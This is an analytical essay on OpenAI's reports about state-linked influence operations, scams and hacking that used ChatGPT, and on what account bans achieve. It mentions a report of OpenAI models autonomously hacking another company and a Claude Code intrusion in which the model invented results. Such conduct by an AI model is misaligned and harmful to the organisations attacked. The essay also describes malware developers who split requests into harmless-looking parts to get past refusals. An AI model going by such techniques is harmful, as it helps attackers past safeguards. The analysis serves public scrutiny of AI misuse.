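Dark Clark is the clearest example of a high rating that does not measure AI's contribution. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. However, Antoniuk reported that they did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

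People did much of the remaining work. The operation's front, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators ran it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and local staff appear to have written most of its content as original research. The operators may also have used other companies' models, but OpenAI could not see that use. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators used AI to save work and that this helped get them caught.

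AI probably contributed more to Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation in the same report, although its rating was lower. Working under seven invented names, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. It rated this part of the operation 4, but rated the social media comments 2 because they drew little engagement.

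The outlets varied in how much they checked submissions. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cited. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. A post there is weaker evidence that an operation broke out into mainstream media than an article an editor accepted. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so outsiders had to find them before assessing the rating.

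Linvill thought AI not only saved the Iranian operators work but also helped them write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared these articles with ones the same people wrote without AI and offered to outlets.

OpenAI also concluded from the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed by then that those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. If "further" means a higher category, this is partly true by definition, because news coverage separates category 4 from category 3. Readership figures would test the claim better than categories do.

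### Does AI text attract a larger audience?

Fish Food is a rare case where readers can compare how tweets from a single prompt performed. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

The large account had about 725 times as many followers as the small one (600,000 against 827), but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views (150,000 against 57), so the difference in followers doesn't fully explain the difference in views. The wording, the time of posting or X's recommendation system might explain the rest. The follower counts date from 26 January 2026 and may have been different when the tweets appeared.

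OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI wrote the tweets. The figures show that AI text can fail to find an audience, but not whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse, because the model wrote every tweet in the batch. Testing that would require posting both kinds from the same accounts, in random order, and comparing the views.

Research on real campaigns is scarce, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied one before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly, a website belonging to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. It copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began to publish rewritten versions. One article contained a note that it came from OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023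 and compared those from before and after the change.

After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoided exaggerating the increase. The articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. To measure this, the researchers estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated its entropy:

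H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i in an article. Entropy is zero if the article belongs entirely to one topic, and rises as it spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, about 55%. Entropy measures variety within articles, so the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. DC Weekly also began to draw on a broader range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media that it translated with AI, which is more direct evidence.

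The researchers ran a survey experiment in which people judged articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and the site did not lose credibility. The operators could therefore publish more without an obvious loss of quality.

The study covers one website, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff. It measured output and persuasiveness, rather than how many people read the site. DC Weekly's operators invented its most successful stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

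These findings are compatible with Nimmo's point about distribution. AI can make propaganda cheaper to produce and a fake outlet more convincing, even if it does not attract readers by itself. Neither gain would raise an operation's rating on the Breakout Scale until the material spread further.

### Scams and unverified losses

OpenAI divides scams into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" creates a strong emotion, and the "sting" takes the money. The stages show where a scam uses AI but do not measure its harm.

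Date Bait, a scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, follows this pattern. The ping, or first contact, was a set of paid social media ads for a fake dating service called Klub Romantis. The ads targeted Indonesian men through keywords such as "golf" and "yachts", and led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the target to Telegram.

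In the zing, human operators and automated messages made the conversation increasingly romantic and sexual. A "mentor" then pressed the target to complete tasks that cost money, such as buying a VIP card or leaving a hotel deposit. In the sting, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented a final large fee, then blocked the victim once he had paid as much as he could.

One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI's report converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was worth about $1,200. The rupiah amounts are therefore a better basis for estimating losses from the report.

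The total losses are much less certain. OpenAI wrote that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in its section on impact it reported only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, and that it could not verify this. The evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their daily reports gave each target a "kill" value, which estimated how much they could take rather than how much they had taken. Staff may also have exaggerated their results to please supervisors, as the Dark Clark operators did.

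Bank records or complaints to the police could confirm the losses. In False Witness, another Cambodian scam in the same report, the FBI and at least one law firm had issued public warnings about people impersonating them. The warnings are evidence that the scam existed, but not of how much it stole. OpenAI thought that how a scam was distributed significantly affected whether it reached its victims, regardless of how much AI the scammers used. In Date Bait, the targeted advertisements seem to have been especially important.

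### The claim that hackers gain no new ability

OpenAI judged early on that its models gave hackers only limited help, and it held that view through 2025. In October 2024, it reported no evidence that threat actors had used its models to achieve breakthroughs in creating new malware (malicious software). In its June 2025 report, OpenAI described ScopeCreep, a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to refine Windows malware, and two groups linked to China, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. It also described people behind fake job applications who tried to automate résumé writing.

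By October 2025, OpenAI held that threat actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. It reported that one group of Chinese-language accounts sought help with phishing and malware, and asked ChatGPT to research further automation through DeepSeek.

This claim covers only OpenAI's models and the activity its investigators found. It is about new techniques, not the amount of harm. A criminal who sends ten times as many convincing phishing emails may find many more victims without gaining a new technique.

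Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. A group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The model sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. The attackers used mostly existing hacking tools and few new techniques, but a small team that can delegate most of an intrusion to AI has an ability that earlier hackers lacked.

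OpenAI's own assessment had also changed by 2026. In its *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, it wrote that malicious actors were using AI to automate reconnaissance, speed up malware development and evade detection, and that they did not need the most advanced models to cause real harm. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models autonomously hacked another company in July 2026. The incident shows that the models' abilities had moved well beyond the basic scripts and phishing drafts of 2024, but no banned user was behind it, so it does not show what threat actors can get from ChatGPT.

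The earlier judgements may still be correct for the accounts OpenAI examined, but they are no longer a reliable guide to what AI can add to an attack. OpenAI's February 2026 compilation contained no hacking case with which to update them.

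## What bans stop, what they miss and what the reports leave out

A ban cuts users off from one company's models. They can still open new accounts or switch to other tools, and OpenAI sees little of what they do elsewhere. In a case from February 2026, OpenAI got a rare view of such activity because a user asked ChatGPT to edit reports about campaigns that other people were running without ChatGPT.

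### The "cyber special operations" account

OpenAI linked one ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports were about "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against foreign targets and against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. CyberScoop noted that the evidence of ChatGPT use came from only one account.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The operators would post negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over immigration, the cost of living and US tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. One idea was to send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

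The model refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that covered all these subjects except Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The user's status report included a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi that OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated. Unrelated people were unlikely to invent the same unusual phrase at the same time, so the posts are strong evidence that the campaign was real. Other claims in the user's reports were harder to check.

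| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found in public | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America had reported fake obituaries and gravestones from August 2023; an X account posted an obituary that month | Who ran the X account |
| Operators filed thousands of reports to get the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, restricted | X had restricted the account, and impostors appeared above it in search results | Whether anyone filed the reports, and whether they caused the restriction |
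| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in Hui's name, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and forged US court documents | No matching public activity | Both claims |
| The user's province had 300 operators, and its teams had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers | No public evidence of the staffing or the models | The number of staff and the use of the models |

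The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal information, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The match ties the user's reports to an operation that other companies had already studied.

The user may have exaggerated for superiors, but some of the figures were unflattering. The user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. The user also wrote that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's search also found little engagement. By 28 November, no video on a YouTube channel that carried the hashtag had more than four views.

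Views are a poor measure of harassment, though, because an abusive message can do harm even if only its target reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. Three accounts that the user named as targets, including Hui's, were still active at the end of November.

If the staffing claim is true, the ban removed one person's editing tool and left hundreds of colleagues at work. OpenAI gained more from what it learned than from the ban, because the hashtag led investigators to posts they could not have found by searching for text from their own models. Social media companies could use the same lead.

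OpenAI learned this only because the user still had access after the refusal. If it had banned the account in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report. OpenAI did not disclose when it first noticed the account or whether it deliberately left the account open. Investigators who wait may learn more about an operation, but their company keeps serving someone they suspect.

### Operators who return

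In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to STORM-2035, an influence operation probably from Iran. It reported more activity by the operation in February and June 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the operators used the first accounts to write articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. Microsoft had already exposed some of the websites. One user asked ChatGPT to write an article arguing that this exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online, but the request suggests operators may try to use exposure as publicity.

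OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) described five more accounts. The user of one used ChatGPT to write articles for both STORM-2035 and IUVM, the Iranian group from the May 2024 report, which suggested an unknown link between the two. This user appeared to rephrase the articles before publishing them, possibly to evade detection. OpenAI still matched them by using its models to compare their meaning, but this is weaker evidence than an exact copy.

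OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the operators kept their different lines of work more separate. They generated about a dozen tweets at a time and posted them only on X, through accounts that posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes. The operation looks smaller than the one in 2024, but operators who separate their work also leave investigators fewer links to follow. The operation had attracted little engagement before the bans, so they do not explain its small audience.

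A Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, also came back. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a new set of accounts that OpenAI banned a year after its first report on the group. The operators were generating far fewer images with OpenAI's models than before. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, independently noticed a drastic fall in the operation's AI images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The timing suggests exposure changed the operators' behaviour, but they had also begun to put more effort into video.

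### Other companies' models and open-weight models

The Stop News operators combined several companies' tools to make their most elaborate videos. OpenAI found that the operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each. They apparently gave these prompts to another company's video model. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. If OpenAI bans such users, they can no longer use ChatGPT to write and translate scripts, but they can still use the other company's video model, and that company may not know about the misuse.

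An actor can also move its work from one provider to another. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation in a detailed report, which allowed OpenAI to link it to the same actor.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider can ban its users. OpenAI described this problem in February 2025 in a case it called Peer Review. Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool found calls for protests about human rights in China, and that they had sent the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain.

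One of the users also asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code mostly relied on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run through Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed the tool, or verify the claims in the sales pitches. Banning the accounts cut off ChatGPT's help with code and marketing, but OpenAI could not switch off the tool itself because it ran on Llama.

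Operators with access to open-weight models do not always prefer them. In June 2026, OpenAI found it "ironic" that operators from China had used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American AI when they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI did not know why they chose ChatGPT. It may have offered better English or been more convenient, and if so, the ban took that advantage away.

### How enforcement can raise costs

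OpenAI's best evidence that enforcement works beyond its own services comes from its investigation of accounts potentially associated with North Korea. OpenAI found web addresses where the hackers had stored malicious programs that security companies did not yet know about. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now reliably detect the programs. This protects potential victims even if the hackers switch to another AI model.

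Refusals have a weaker effect. In a malware case from October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models rejected direct requests for malicious code, so the Russian-speaking developers asked for harmless-looking parts and probably assembled them elsewhere. This takes more skill than asking for a finished program, but the developers still received useful code. OpenAI acknowledged that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a grey zone, where the same request could be innocent. Refusing all such requests would also deny help to many legitimate programmers and translators.

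Scammers also have to repair the damage from enforcement. After WhatsApp banned "investment groups" run by a scam centre that was probably in Cambodia, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the ban on a competitor's false reports. They sent one of these messages to an OpenAI investigator. The excuse may have persuaded some victims to stay.

These examples make it plausible that enforcement makes malicious use harder, but OpenAI has not measured by how much. It could report how long banned actors take to return, how many accounts they lose, and whether their output falls. An actor that returns within a day has probably lost much less than one that needs several months to rebuild.

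### Selection and missing totals

The published cases are a poor basis for estimating how much misuse OpenAI catches. In October 2025, OpenAI described its findings on users linked to the Chinese government as "a selection of our disruptions" and "a limited snapshot". The reports do not explain how OpenAI chooses which cases to include. They also leave out the operators OpenAI failed to detect, so careless operators are probably overrepresented.

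The totals are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI counts networks of very different sizes, which gives little indication of how many users it banned. The "cyber special operations" case involved one account, the Iranian case from February 2025 involved five, and a scheme with fake job applicants involved dozens. The reports give no total for wrongful bans.

Some of the figures in the reports are difficult to use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for fraud. But OpenAI can count only the fraud it recognises, so the true ratio is lower if its systems miss many scammers.

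Outsiders have corrected OpenAI at least once. OpenAI first gave Stop News a 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with the operation. VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to 2. The researchers could correct this because the websites were public.

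### The June 2026 report and OpenAI's own interests

OpenAI's report of 10 June 2026 concerned criticism of an industry in which OpenAI has a large financial interest. In the first of the report's two cases, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", users posed as Americans and generated comments and cartoons about data centres driving up household electricity bills. The users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

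The users based some of this material on a real regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays for electricity supply to be available in the future. Accounts on X posted the comments with links to real news stories. The users also asked ChatGPT to write insults against the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but it refused. In a new tactic, they posed as Chinese immigrants and encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise American policy on YouTube.

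Users in the second case, "Tech and Tariffs", generated cartoons criticizing US tariffs and technology policy. They told ChatGPT to depict President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for.

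OpenAI connected this second case to X accounts that claimed hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data, which it called entirely false. Its models had not written these posts, so it relied on how the accounts behaved. The accounts repeatedly promoted posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X had suspended the accounts that quoted that tweet, apparently on its own initiative. This supports the judgement that the accounts were fake, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's word that no data leaked.

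Neither campaign achieved much. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data centre material and rated "Tech and Tariffs" 1 on the Breakout Scale. It also called the argument over American AI "a legitimate debate". WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story from the same day, quoted Ben Nimmo as saying of the data centre dispute that "the debate existed already." The story cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

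Critics objected to the report's framing and timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient", since OpenAI was pushing for more data centres as a matter of national competition with China. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* warned that developers could use such findings to dismiss genuine local concerns. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts "claimed" electricity prices were rising, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centres. OpenAI still had a strong interest in the subject that summer, when, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, it was expanding its data centre project, Stargate, while states tightened their scrutiny of power, water and local costs.

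Politicians were already blaming foreign influence before OpenAI published its findings. A week earlier, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, had asked for a briefing on possible Chinese involvement. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data centre, had accused two local groups of working for the Chinese government. Both groups denied it, and NPR found that one of them had reported revenue of only about $200,000 in 2024.

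OpenAI's findings do not support accusations of this kind, but soon became part of the political argument. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cited them alongside Senator Tom Cotton's request for a Justice Department investigation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that such reports would reinforce the narrative of foreign interference whatever they concluded. It also quoted the Chinese embassy in Washington, which had not read the report but rejected "groundless attacks or smears".

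Linvill's team at Clemson looked independently for a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centres. "We haven't found much," he told NPR. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the people discussing data centres were expressing their real opinions.

The conflict of interest is not evidence that OpenAI invented the accounts. OpenAI reported that the campaigns had failed and that the debate was genuine, which both weaken the case for blaming China. The conflict is a stronger reason to question why OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns with almost no audience. OpenAI justified this by comparing them with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies, and argued that small operations can reveal which messages a government is testing. That is a reasonable purpose for an early warning. Readers would have more reason to trust the selection if OpenAI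 also reported equally small campaigns in favour of data centres, or explained why it had found none.

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made a broader objection to the June 2025 report. In *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a newsletter post republished by the National Education Policy Center, she argued that OpenAI was presenting itself as America's defender against China to help its lobbying and draw attention away from its own responsibility for the misuse. She also criticised the company for refusing to give its models' text a watermark, which would help others recognise it. She asked journalists to question OpenAI's account, because the NPR story that prompted her post had relied entirely on the company. NPR did so a year later, when it consulted Linvill and the accused groups for its story on data centres.

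### What other companies disclose

Other AI companies' reports fill some of these gaps. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed reports by Google and Anthropic because they covered parts of the threat it could not see. Microsoft and Google also have information from services other than AI models. Both had linked a fake job applicant scheme to North Korea. OpenAI saw similar activity in its accounts but could not determine where the users were.

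Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's, since it also has to infer much from prompts. In its November 2025 report on hacking with Claude Code, Anthropic estimated how many organisations the attackers targeted and how much of the work the AI did. OpenAI gave no comparable estimates for the hacking cases it reported the previous month. But Anthropic also decides which cases to publish, and it withheld the data behind its accusations of model copying.

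OpenAI's analysis of the Takaichi campaign links to a spreadsheet of Spamouflage indicators that Meta released in 2023. Outside researchers can search a list like this for accounts and websites without seeing anyone's private conversations. OpenAI's own analysis includes screenshots, hashtags and a few account names, but these are harder to reuse because readers have to extract them by hand.
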